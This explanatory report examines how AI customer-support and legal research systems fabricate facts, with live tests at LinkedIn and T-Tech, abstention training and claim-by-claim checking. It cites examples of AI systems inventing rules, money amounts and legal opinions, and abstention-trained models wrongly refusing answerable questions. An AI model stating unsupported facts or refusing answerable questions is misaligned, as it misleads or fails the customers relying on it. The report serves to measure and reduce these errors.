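LinkedIn also ran a two-week randomised test on real support traffic. Half of the users got the original agent, which had a handwritten prompt and fixed retrieval, and the other half got the new system.

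| Outcome | Original agent | New system | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | 4.8 (3.8 to 5.7) |
| Users sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | 30.6 (23.6 to 37.6) |

The first two outcomes come from large samples of about 88,700 and 40,900 conversations. Wang and colleagues checked whether several conversations from the same user affected the result, which they did not do in the offline test, and the gains remained clear. The routing figures come from a fixed set of 356 labelled decisions for each system. Routing improved the most, but the new system still sent about three in ten cases to the wrong team.

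The gain for questions may be smaller than it looks. The original agent averaged 1.20 conversations per user (42,982 conversations with 35,867 users), and the new one averaged 1.33 (45,669 with 34,334). If people came back because the first answer hadn't helped, each abandoned attempt could count as a conversation resolved without a person. Counting handovers to a person per user avoids this problem, and that figure fell only 4%, from about 0.79 to 0.76. The two groups also differ by 1,533 users, which an even random split would almost never produce. The two agents may have classified some conversations differently, in which case the groups aren't fully comparable. The cancellation figures show neither the rise in repeat conversations nor the uneven split.

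None of the three outcomes measures fabrication. A user who believes an invented rule has no reason to ask for a person, so a false answer can count as a success. For example, customers who accepted the login rule that Cursor's support bot invented would have improved its score on this measure. LinkedIn also tracked customer satisfaction, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, response times and moderation incidents, and none got worse. These measures would detect a rude or slow agent more easily than a confident false statement. LinkedIn runs groundedness checks on live conversations, so it could presumably publish a live fabrication rate, but the paper doesn't include one.

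The live test also can't show which change helped, because LinkedIn introduced the tuned prompt, the search tool and the continuous evaluation together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating their effects would take a different experiment. LinkedIn could randomly switch each component on or off for each user. Half of the users would then have each component, so the test could measure its average effect about as precisely as the live test measured the combined effect.

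LinkedIn planned a four-week test but stopped it after two weeks because the results were already clear. The team corrected its statistics for stopping early, so the shorter test doesn't undermine the gains. But a weekly tuning loop would complete only about two rounds in that time, too few to show whether the agent keeps improving or slowly adapts to its judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues also note that the evidence comes from one company, that the system relies on closed models, and that their controlled translation test covered only English and Chinese.

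The most important limit of the grounding rules is that they can't supply an answer missing from the knowledge base. They can stop the agent from inventing one, but somebody has to write the missing article, and further prompt tuning won't change that. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a way to find such gaps. While helping customers, human support agents flag any policy or unwritten practice they relied on that is missing from the knowledge base. LinkedIn's agent already hands many of its hardest questions to people, who could flag gaps in the same way.

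## A customer support agent trained to make supported claims

LinkedIn left its language model unchanged and tuned the prompt and documents around it. T-Tech also tried tuning the prompt, but most answers were still flagged. It got much better results by retraining the model. T-Tech's agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers invite friends to apply for products and can earn a bonus.

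The agent that Stoianov and colleagues describe can look up a customer's applications and offers, and it can search 12 files of rules and FAQs. It then answers, asks a question, hands the conversation to a person, or returns it to the bank's general support system. It can't change anything in the customer's account.

### Why past replies make poor examples

Supervised fine-tuning, the obvious way to train such an agent, teaches the model to imitate example replies, here those written by the bank's support staff. Some of these replies can be wrong or state rules that have since changed, and others may rest on information the agent can't see. For example, a staff member might check an internal payment record and write, "Your bonus will arrive on Friday." The reply is true, but a model that imitates it without access to the record learns to promise dates it hasn't checked.

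To find out how common this is, T-Tech had GPT-5.2 split 2,760 past replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each one against the sources available to the agent. The sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims. Of the roughly 2,190 others, about 1,130 depended on missing or incomplete customer data, 580 on general rules that the knowledge base lacked, and 480 on procedure, such as whether the bank can reconsider a decision. Staff mistakes seemed rare, affecting at most about 5% of the examples people inspected. Stoianov and colleagues don't count outdated replies separately.

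The checker also flagged some supported claims by mistake. On 100 examples, 66% of the claims it flagged were unsupported, and it caught 90% of the unsupported claims. If those rates hold for all the claims, about 18% lacked support, compared with the 25% it flagged.

The unsupported claims helped editors see what to add to the knowledge base. For example, editors added that a customer's status updates within 96 hours after they meet the programme's requirements.

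T-Tech also tried deleting the unsupported claims and training on what was left. The resulting agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 doing the agent's job. The deleted claims may often have been the ones customers needed.

### Turning claims into a reward

The method that worked best uses staff replies as a partial checklist. It trains the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same message:

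1. GPT-5.2 splits the staff reply into claims and keeps those that the agent's sources support.
2. The model being trained, Qwen3.6-27B, handles the same conversation eight times. Each time it chooses its own searches and writes its own reply.
3. GPT-5.5 judges the eight attempts. Precision, p, measures how well the evidence from that attempt supports the reply's claims. Coverage, c, measures how much of the checklist the reply includes, and the judge lowers it if the reply misses what the customer wanted.
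4. A formula turns these scores into one reward for the whole reply. An unsupported claim lowers the reward through p, and a verified claim raises it through c.
5. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and replies with a negative result less likely.

The formula is

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × (1 − 0.6v) × w.

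Here q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the model opened, v is the severity of any broken rules, and w is a penalty for overlong or malformed attempts, which equals 1 when there is nothing to penalise. All five variables (p, c, q, v and w) lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose an invited friend asks what they still have to do to qualify. The checklist has four claims: the bank has approved the application, the friend must make a purchase, the deadline is 30 June, and the status updates within 96 hours. The model opens the right section and replies with three supported claims, two of them from the checklist. The reward is 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) + 0.2 = 0.85. If the model adds "Your card will arrive on Tuesday" with no record of a delivery date, p falls to 0.75 and the reward to 0.64.

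This table compares those two replies with two others, using a group of four to keep it short:

| Reply | p | c | v | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supported claims | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| The same, plus an invented delivery date | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | +0.09 |
| The full checklist, plus the inviter's bonus | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Written from memory, with no supporting evidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |

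The third reply loses 30% of its reward because the programme's rules forbid telling an invited friend what the inviter earns. The figure came from the customer's records, so a groundedness check would have passed it.

The reply written from memory is so poor that the reply with the invented date is above average, so this round of training would make the invented-date reply slightly more likely. Once the model stops producing replies as poor as the one from memory, the average of the other three is 0.73, and the invented date puts its reply below that average. GRPO therefore removes the worst behaviour first. The model learns nothing from a group in which every reply has the same reward.

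### What happened when the reward left something out

T-Tech tested several versions of the reward on 500 past conversations that its old bot had failed to handle. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged any answer that contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to or replaces part of the row above it.

| What the reward included | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Requests given a text answer |
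|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Credit for opening the right sections | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Penalty for breaking rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Precision given more weight than coverage | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
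| Final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone made the model worse than before training, because extra claims carried no penalty. Rewarding precision alone reduced errors but encouraged short, evasive replies. The credit for opening sections was necessary because earlier versions of the agent had almost stopped searching. Doubling that credit raised the flagged share to 30.7%, perhaps because the model could then earn a high reward with a weaker answer.

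The final version replaced the general rule penalty with ten specific checks, which T-Tech based on comments from staff who had reviewed 674 answers. It also added the penalty for overlong attempts. Training reduced errors, but the final agent still addressed the customer's need less often than the untrained model did.

### The live test

T-Tech then compared the agent with the bot it was meant to replace, in an eight-day randomised test. The old bot was a dialogue tree. It sorted requests into 29 intents and followed one of 20 fixed scenarios, which looked up records or sent prewritten text.

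| Outcome | Old bot | Trained agent | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% | 17,552 and 17,745 conversations |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | The same test |
| At least one consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% | 747 interactions in total |
| At least one critical error | Not reported | 0.7% (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%) | 722 segments |

Staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. In the four full weeks of monitoring that followed, the agent closed between 84.4% and 87.8% of conversations without involving staff. Some of those conversations may have closed without solving the customer's problem, but the fall in return visits suggests that customers weren't simply giving up.

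Most of this gain probably came from replacing the dialogue tree, not from the training. In an earlier nine-day trial with the same kind of agent, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without T-Tech's training, and the trained model closed 84.4%. T-Tech wanted its own model mainly to control costs and avoid relying on an outside company.

Professional assessors reviewed the conversations without knowing which system had handled them, and an error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. The published categories of consultation error are ignoring a customer's frustration, asking unnecessary questions, and giving advice, asking questions or taking actions that are irrelevant to the customer's needs. Irrelevant actions fell from 17.1% of interactions to 1.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although that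 could be due to chance.

Critical errors are those that assessors marked as serious under the bank's own criteria, which the paper doesn't specify. The 0.7% is about five of the 722 segments. It can't be compared with the 9.3%, because that figure includes minor errors and comes from a different sample, one of interactions rather than segments. There is also no critical-error rate for the old bot, so the test doesn't show whether serious mistakes became more or less common.

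In the weeks after the test, assessors found consultation errors in 12.07% of 13,615 reviewed conversations, compared with 9.3% during the test. If about half of the test's 747 interactions came from the new agent, the 9.3% figure has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the apparent rise may be due to chance or a change in the questions. The new agent's average satisfaction score during the test was 4.38, which wasn't statistically different from the old bot's 4.45. Afterwards, its average was between 4.08 and 4.10, which T-Tech describes as stable from week to week.

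### How often the agent made things up

None of the published error categories covers false statements, so the fall from 25.9% to 9.3% doesn't show whether fabrication changed. The old bot would also be a poor baseline for measuring fabrication because it used prewritten text.

The nine-day trial has better evidence. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each trained model, looking for facts that neither the knowledge base nor the customer's records supported. They found such facts in 5.0% of answers from the model that had imitated GPT-5.5 and 0.6% of answers from the model trained with the final reward. If each conversation counts as one answer, that is about 40 answers compared with 5, and the true rate for the better model could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.5%. LinkedIn's study lacks a live fabrication rate like this. The test traffic suggests that the agent handles nearly 5,000 conversations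 a day at full scale, so a 0.6% rate could still mean about 30 unsupported answers daily.

In the offline test, the training nearly eliminated claims with no source but did much less to reduce misreadings of sources. The judge found outside knowledge in 6.0% of the imitating model's answers and 0.8% of the final model's, while distortions of the evidence fell only from 10.2% to 8.0%. As an example of a distortion, Stoianov and colleagues describe a model that finds the rule that the status updates within 96 hours but tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

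The offline rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final model's answers, while Kimi K3, a judge from another company, flagged 1.5%. But all four judges T-Tech tried found fewer errors from the final model than from the imitating one.

### Fine-tuning that increased fabrication

Training can also make fabrication much worse. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They then asked for summaries of 240 texts and counted how many summaries contained an invented amount of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion".

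The share rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and adding financial questions and arithmetic exercises to the training raised it to 90.8%. The detailed results don't support the 98% given in the abstract. The arithmetic training improved the model's calculations, so poor arithmetic didn't cause the inventions.

In one test, the source text included the 142% growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The fine-tuned model reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. It seems to have learned a template for financial summaries and filled it in regardless of the source. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries.

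Errors by the automatic detector explain little of the increase. Most of the original model's flagged summaries were false alarms, in which the model had correctly copied amounts from company filings. In a sample that people also labelled, the detector missed one of 88 summaries with an invented amount. When the source contained no amounts, the detector flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries and 96.7% of the fine-tuned model's.

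The training signal probably explains much of the difference from T-Tech's result. Li and Liu trained their model only to imitate examples, which rewards it for predicting their words without checking whether the model's own writing matches the source. Their examples also gave no signal for when to leave a number out. T-Tech's reward depended on whether each reply matched the evidence the model had just looked up, so an invented amount would have lowered the reward.

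Imitation doesn't always increase fabrication. At T-Tech, training a model to imitate GPT-5.5 cut the share of flagged answers from 68.6% to 13.6%. The training examples included searches as well as replies, and T-Tech had removed the examples its judge flagged. Without that filter, the share was 19.5%. Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent fabrication either, as the coverage-only reward showed. Whether the training signal depends on the evidence seems to matter most, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

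### Training a model to decline

If the passages don't contain the answer, the model also has to learn to say so. T-Tech's reward gives partial credit for an honest refusal when the request can't be answered. A refusal that makes no factual claims can earn up to 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.39, before any credit for searching. That is more than a reply with no supported claims gets, which is zero, but well below the reward for a good answer.

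The size of this credit is hard to get right. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for declining. This r acts like the threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, so when r is 0.05, a model should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5%. In practice, a model without prior training in search declined 99.9% of questions. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because declining is much easier than searching in several steps.

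They got better results by first teaching the model to search and then varying the credit it received for declining to answer. The credit was higher on questions the model usually got wrong, and lower whenever the model began to decline too often. Out of 1,000 questions, correct answers fell from 552 to 529 while wrong answers fell from about 436 to 279, or roughly seven fewer wrong answers for each correct one lost. A fixed credit of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers but only 488 correct ones.

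Another approach trains a model to recognize when it has enough evidence to answer. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) paired a question with four sets of passages. If the question were where a film's director was born, the first set would be unrelated, the second would only name the director, the third would also give the birthplace, and the fourth would add extra material to the third. The model had to decline to answer from the first two sets and answer from the other two.

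Their 3-billion-parameter model declined 93.4% of the insufficient sets but favoured answering only 83.3% of those that were just sufficient, which implies a false refusal rate of about 17%. A version trained only on answerable examples never declined. An existing method that teaches the model a special rejection token did almost as well on the insufficient sets (92.5%) and much better on the sufficient ones (93.0%). Sato and colleagues' method did slightly better on other unanswerable questions, giving unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the rejection-token method.

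A model trained to abstain can decline far more answerable questions when the material is unfamiliar. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, some of them about items added after the date of the documents. One 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. A version trained to abstain, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had no training in abstention, declined 73.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 97.4% of the answerable ones.

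At those rates, given 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, Trust-Align would correctly decline 89 and wrongly refuse 508. Llama would correctly decline 74 and wrongly refuse 23. Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moved the three models they tested along the trade-off between the two errors without improving the trade-off itself. One of the three was *Abstain-R1* (2026), which learns to decline and then say what information is missing, so the user at least has something to do next.

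When models could request up to two more rounds of search, the average rate at which they correctly declined to answer fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. One model correctly declined a question about a new creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it found a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube, and answered from that.

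Near misses like this also test abstention better than unrelated passages do. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models correctly declined 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only 81.9% of the time across all unanswerable cases, which included plausible passages without the answer. An operator that tests only with unrelated passages will overestimate how often its assistant declines when it should.

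*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to decline to answer often doesn't carry over to new subjects, and that further fine-tuning can weaken this behavior. An operator that retrains its assistant, even just to improve its tone, should therefore retest it with both answerable and unanswerable questions.

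## A Korean financial chatbot: counting and catching errors in live use

T-Tech's best model stated unsupported facts in about 0.6% of its live answers. A field test of a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents gave a much higher estimate, 21.9%, but that figure counts more kinds of error and depends on two untested assumptions. *K-FinHallu*, a 2026 paper by Cho, Lee and colleagues at the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, reports the test but doesn't name the company that runs the chatbot.

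### From 224 confirmed errors to 21.9%

Human assessors read 2,265 of the chatbot's answers and flagged 960 as errors. Their reasons included outdated source documents, answers that needed trimming and poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot, as well as hallucinations. Finance experts then looked closely at 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimate multiplies the two shares:

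960/2,265 × 224/434 ≈ 0.424 × 0.516 ≈ 21.9%.

That amounts to about 496 bad answers, of which the experts actually saw 224.

The calculation assumes that the 434 inspected answers resemble the other 526 flagged ones, but Cho and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 434. If the experts started with the answers that looked most like inventions, the rest would contain fewer. The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged answers contain no hallucinations. That is unlikely, because a plausible invented detail is easy to miss, and any missed cases would make the true rate higher than the calculated one.

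| Share of the 526 uninspected flagged answers that are hallucinations | Share of the 1,305 unflagged answers that are hallucinations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 25% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 51.6% (the published estimate) | 0% | 21.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 33.1% |
| 51.6% | 5% | 24.8% |
| 51.6% | 10% | 27.6% |

Random sampling error is only about two points either way, so the assumptions matter more than the sample size. An operator can check both assumptions with little effort by choosing the flagged answers for inspection at random and having the experts inspect some unflagged answers too. If they found no hallucinations in 200 random unflagged answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate among such answers, which would add at most 0.9 points to the total.

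The questions may also differ from what customers ask. Cho and colleagues describe the trial as an internal field test, and the flagged errors included attacks that the chatbot mishandled, so some testers were probably trying to make it fail.

### What the 224 errors were

| Type | What the chatbot did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Added a detail (73) or an opinion (9) that the passages don't support | 82 | 36.6% |
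| False acceptance | Answered although the passages didn't contain the answer | 65 | 29.0% |
| Contradictory | Contradicted the passages or its own earlier reply | 45 | 20.1% |
| Irrelevance | Missed a condition in the question, or answered a different one | 21 | 9.4% |
| False refusal | Declined although the passages contained the answer | 11 | 4.9% |

The last two types aren't fabrications. A false refusal states no fact about the bank's products, and an irrelevant answer can be true. Excluding them leaves 192 cases and lowers the estimate from 21.9% to 18.8%.

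Nearly half of the contradictions were wrong numbers. Another 11 came from misunderstood financial terms, similar to the error of the assistant that confused BMW's "idle" and "standby" states. In the 65 false acceptances, the chatbot answered when it should have abstained, although a better search might have found an answer for some of them.

### How well models spot these errors

Cho and colleagues also built a benchmark to test whether language models can detect such errors. They started with 202 error-free conversations about Korean financial documents. To create most types of error, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash made small changes to a reply, such as replacing "credit loan" with "mortgage loan" or dropping the word "only". Half of the 808 test items contain an error.

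Gemini-2.5-Flash was the best off-the-shelf detector. It caught 84% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 11% of the error-free replies. GPT-5 had a similar false alarm rate but caught only 78% of the errors. The small model Llama-3.1-8B caught 96% but also flagged about 88% of the error-free replies. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

In live use, fewer than half of the answers are wrong, so a larger share of the alarms will be false than on the benchmark. Suppose Gemini-2.5-Flash checks 1,000 answers with the accuracy it had on the benchmark. If 22% of the answers are bad, it flags about 271, of which 184 are bad. If only 5% are bad, it flags about 148, of which 42 are bad. An operator that blocked every flagged answer in the second case would block 106 good answers along with the 42 bad ones.

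The subtler errors were much harder to catch. GPT-5 detected 82% of the irrelevant replies written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini. GPT-4o's irrelevant replies tended to be off topic, while Gemini's gave a related fact from the same document instead of the one requested. In one case, the question was when monitoring of a new rule would begin, and Gemini gave the date the rule took effect.

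Detectors can also mistake justified refusals for errors. When GPT-5 had to sort replies into four classes, it recognised only 35% of the justified refusals as correct. It seems to have treated refusal itself as an error. A small Qwen model that Cho and colleagues trained for the task recognised 85%, and across all four classes it scored 89.6% to GPT-5's 85.5%. But largely the same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test, so its lead could shrink on real mistakes.

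### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong, so many systems first split the answer into claims. In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot drafts this reply: "You can repay your loan early. The fee is 1.2% in the first three years, and we waive it for customers over 65." The draft makes three claims, about early repayment, the fee and the waiver. The retrieved passages support the first two but don't mention a waiver.

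The software can compare each claim with the passages using an entailment model or an LLM judge. An entailment model, usually a small classifier, takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A groundedness check has to reject both contradicted claims, such as a fee of 2%, and claims that are neither supported nor contradicted, such as the waiver. An LLM judge can do the same task. It costs more and takes longer, but a large model is better at combining several passages.

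Small models can work well in a narrow field. Poey, Liu and Zhong, in *RAGulator*, trained several to detect text that departs from its sources, using banks' credit policies and sustainability reports. The best, a version of the compact language model DeBERTa, was also fast and simple to run. Small entailment models have more trouble when a rule is in one document and its exception is in another. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, try to solve this by grouping related sentences from different documents before the model checks the claim.

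A naive checker would flag a sentence like "I'm happy to help with that" because no help page supports it, even though it contains nothing to check. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues addressed this problem with two models in 2024, in early work on customer service conversations from four large brands. The first model filters out sentences that make no checkable claim, such as small talk and questions, and the second compares the rest with the knowledge base.

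When a claim fails the check, the software can block the whole reply, delete the claim, rewrite it or pass the conversation to a person. Deleting the waiver from the bank's draft would leave a correct answer. But if the checker wrongly rejected the statement about the fee, deleting it would leave the customer believing that early repayment is free. GOV.UK Chat's check on its drafts looks mainly for forbidden content, so it might not catch the waiver.

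### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measures how such repairs affect answers. It uses RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers with unsupported passages marked by people. A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. According to the human labels, 740 of these contained unsupported passages and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so these could not be repaired.

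A simple program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B then judged whether the source supported each one, and the software turned the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" into a score:

support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. The researchers tried three repairs on the same claims:

- Delete the claim.
- Replace it with the closest text in the source, or delete it if that text fails a check.
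- Have a smaller model rewrite it, and fall back on replacement and then deletion if the new version fails.

The check rejected any new text containing a number, date or name that wasn't in the source, and then scored the text for support again.

One answer contained the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison."

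Three LLM judges then checked the answers for unsupported content before and after repair. The table shows the percentage-point drop in the share of answers with such content.

| Repair | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 | 64% |
| Replace | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 | 75% |
| Rewrite | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 | 80% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so we can be fairly confident that deletion removes the most unsupported content and rewriting the least. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Gemma flagged 99% of the original answers and at least 95% after every repair, so it could barely detect an improvement. Qwen's larger figures may overstate the benefit, because Qwen also selected the claims to repair. Llama's figures are probably the most reliable of the three, although its labels also differed from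 the human ones often.

The repairs also changed many answers that didn't need repair. The claim checker found 86% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, but people had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer.

Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were still useful, and the amount of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. In one case the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu, which counts as text kept. A sensible rule for a bank might be to delete an unsupported aside but hand the conversation to a person when the rejected claim concerns a fee, a deadline or who qualifies.

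### The legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Companies that sell legal research software once claimed that retrieval had largely solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in its Westlaw database.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested those claims with 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as "incomplete".

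| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI if the rate covers all questions, but it gave so few complete answers that it looks as unreliable as the Westlaw tool if the rate covers only those. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error.

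Some mistakes show how narrow the vendors' promise was. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case decided by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in that the case existed. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

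Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected. LawSites (2024) quotes Thomson Reuters as saying that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it wasn't designed for and should have tested the Westlaw tool. The company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. When it then granted access, that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that LexisNexis told Law360 its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination".

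The products have changed since 2024, and later tests haven't repeated the original one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes one of the 2024 researchers, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have got about 50%. The study tested different features of the products on a specialised task, so its accuracy figures don't show whether the 33% and 17% have fallen.

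Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports better results for other products. Three legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on about 200 research questions, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four did better overall than a group of lawyers working without AI. But vendors had to opt in and could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. The scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

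Most vendors have stopped promising hallucination-free answers, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Hallucinations still cause problems for lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. An error rate can't be calculated from that count because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. An earlier tally of about 400 cases came largely from consumer chatbots, as Afane and colleagues note, so it is also of little use for judging specialised tools.

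### Why published rates are hard to compare

The definition of hallucination can change which model ranks better. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash answer 404 of the benchmark's questions, and an LLM judge classified the replies. Under the paper's full definition, GPT-4o hallucinated in 214 replies (53%) and Gemini in 68 (17%). But 186 of GPT-4o's 214 were false refusals. Only 14 of its replies (3.5%) had contradictory, unsupported or irrelevant content, compared with 21 of Gemini's (5.2%).

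An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested a system built on GPT-5 with questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The answers made about 18 claims each. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), which is close to the observed rate.

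Using a different set of questions can change the rate of faulty answers just as much. The same GPT-5 system gave a faulty answer to 8.3% of questions about a national civil code from an existing benchmark, but to 33.8% of 71 new questions that a legal expert wrote about the same code. Neither set necessarily resembles the questions the public would ask.

Measured error rates also depend on the grader. Human labels marked 81% of Mulakkayala and colleagues' 916 answers as faulty, while the three LLM judges marked 91%, 94% and 99%. Human answer keys contain mistakes too. The key for the unemployment insurance questions came from government lawyers, and when Afane and colleagues checked the apparent errors of their own research tool, they found that the lawyers had missed many legal provisions. Correcting the key raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team didn't make the same corrections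 for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, so the true scores of those two tools may differ from the published ones.

An operator that has compared its judge with human labels, as LinkedIn did, can correct for some of this. Let s be the share of bad answers that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is p, the judge will flag a share sp + f(1 − p) of all answers. Solving for p gives

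p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

On the Korean benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash has an s of 0.84 and an f of 0.11. If it flagged 25% of live answers, the true error rate would be about 19%. If it flagged 12%, the true error rate would be only about 1%, because nearly all the alarms would be false. The correction works only if s and f are the same on live answers as on the labelled ones, and only if the judge can tell good answers from bad. Gemma flagged 99.6% of the faulty answers in the repair study and 97.7% of the clean ones, so no formula could produce a useful error rate from its verdicts.
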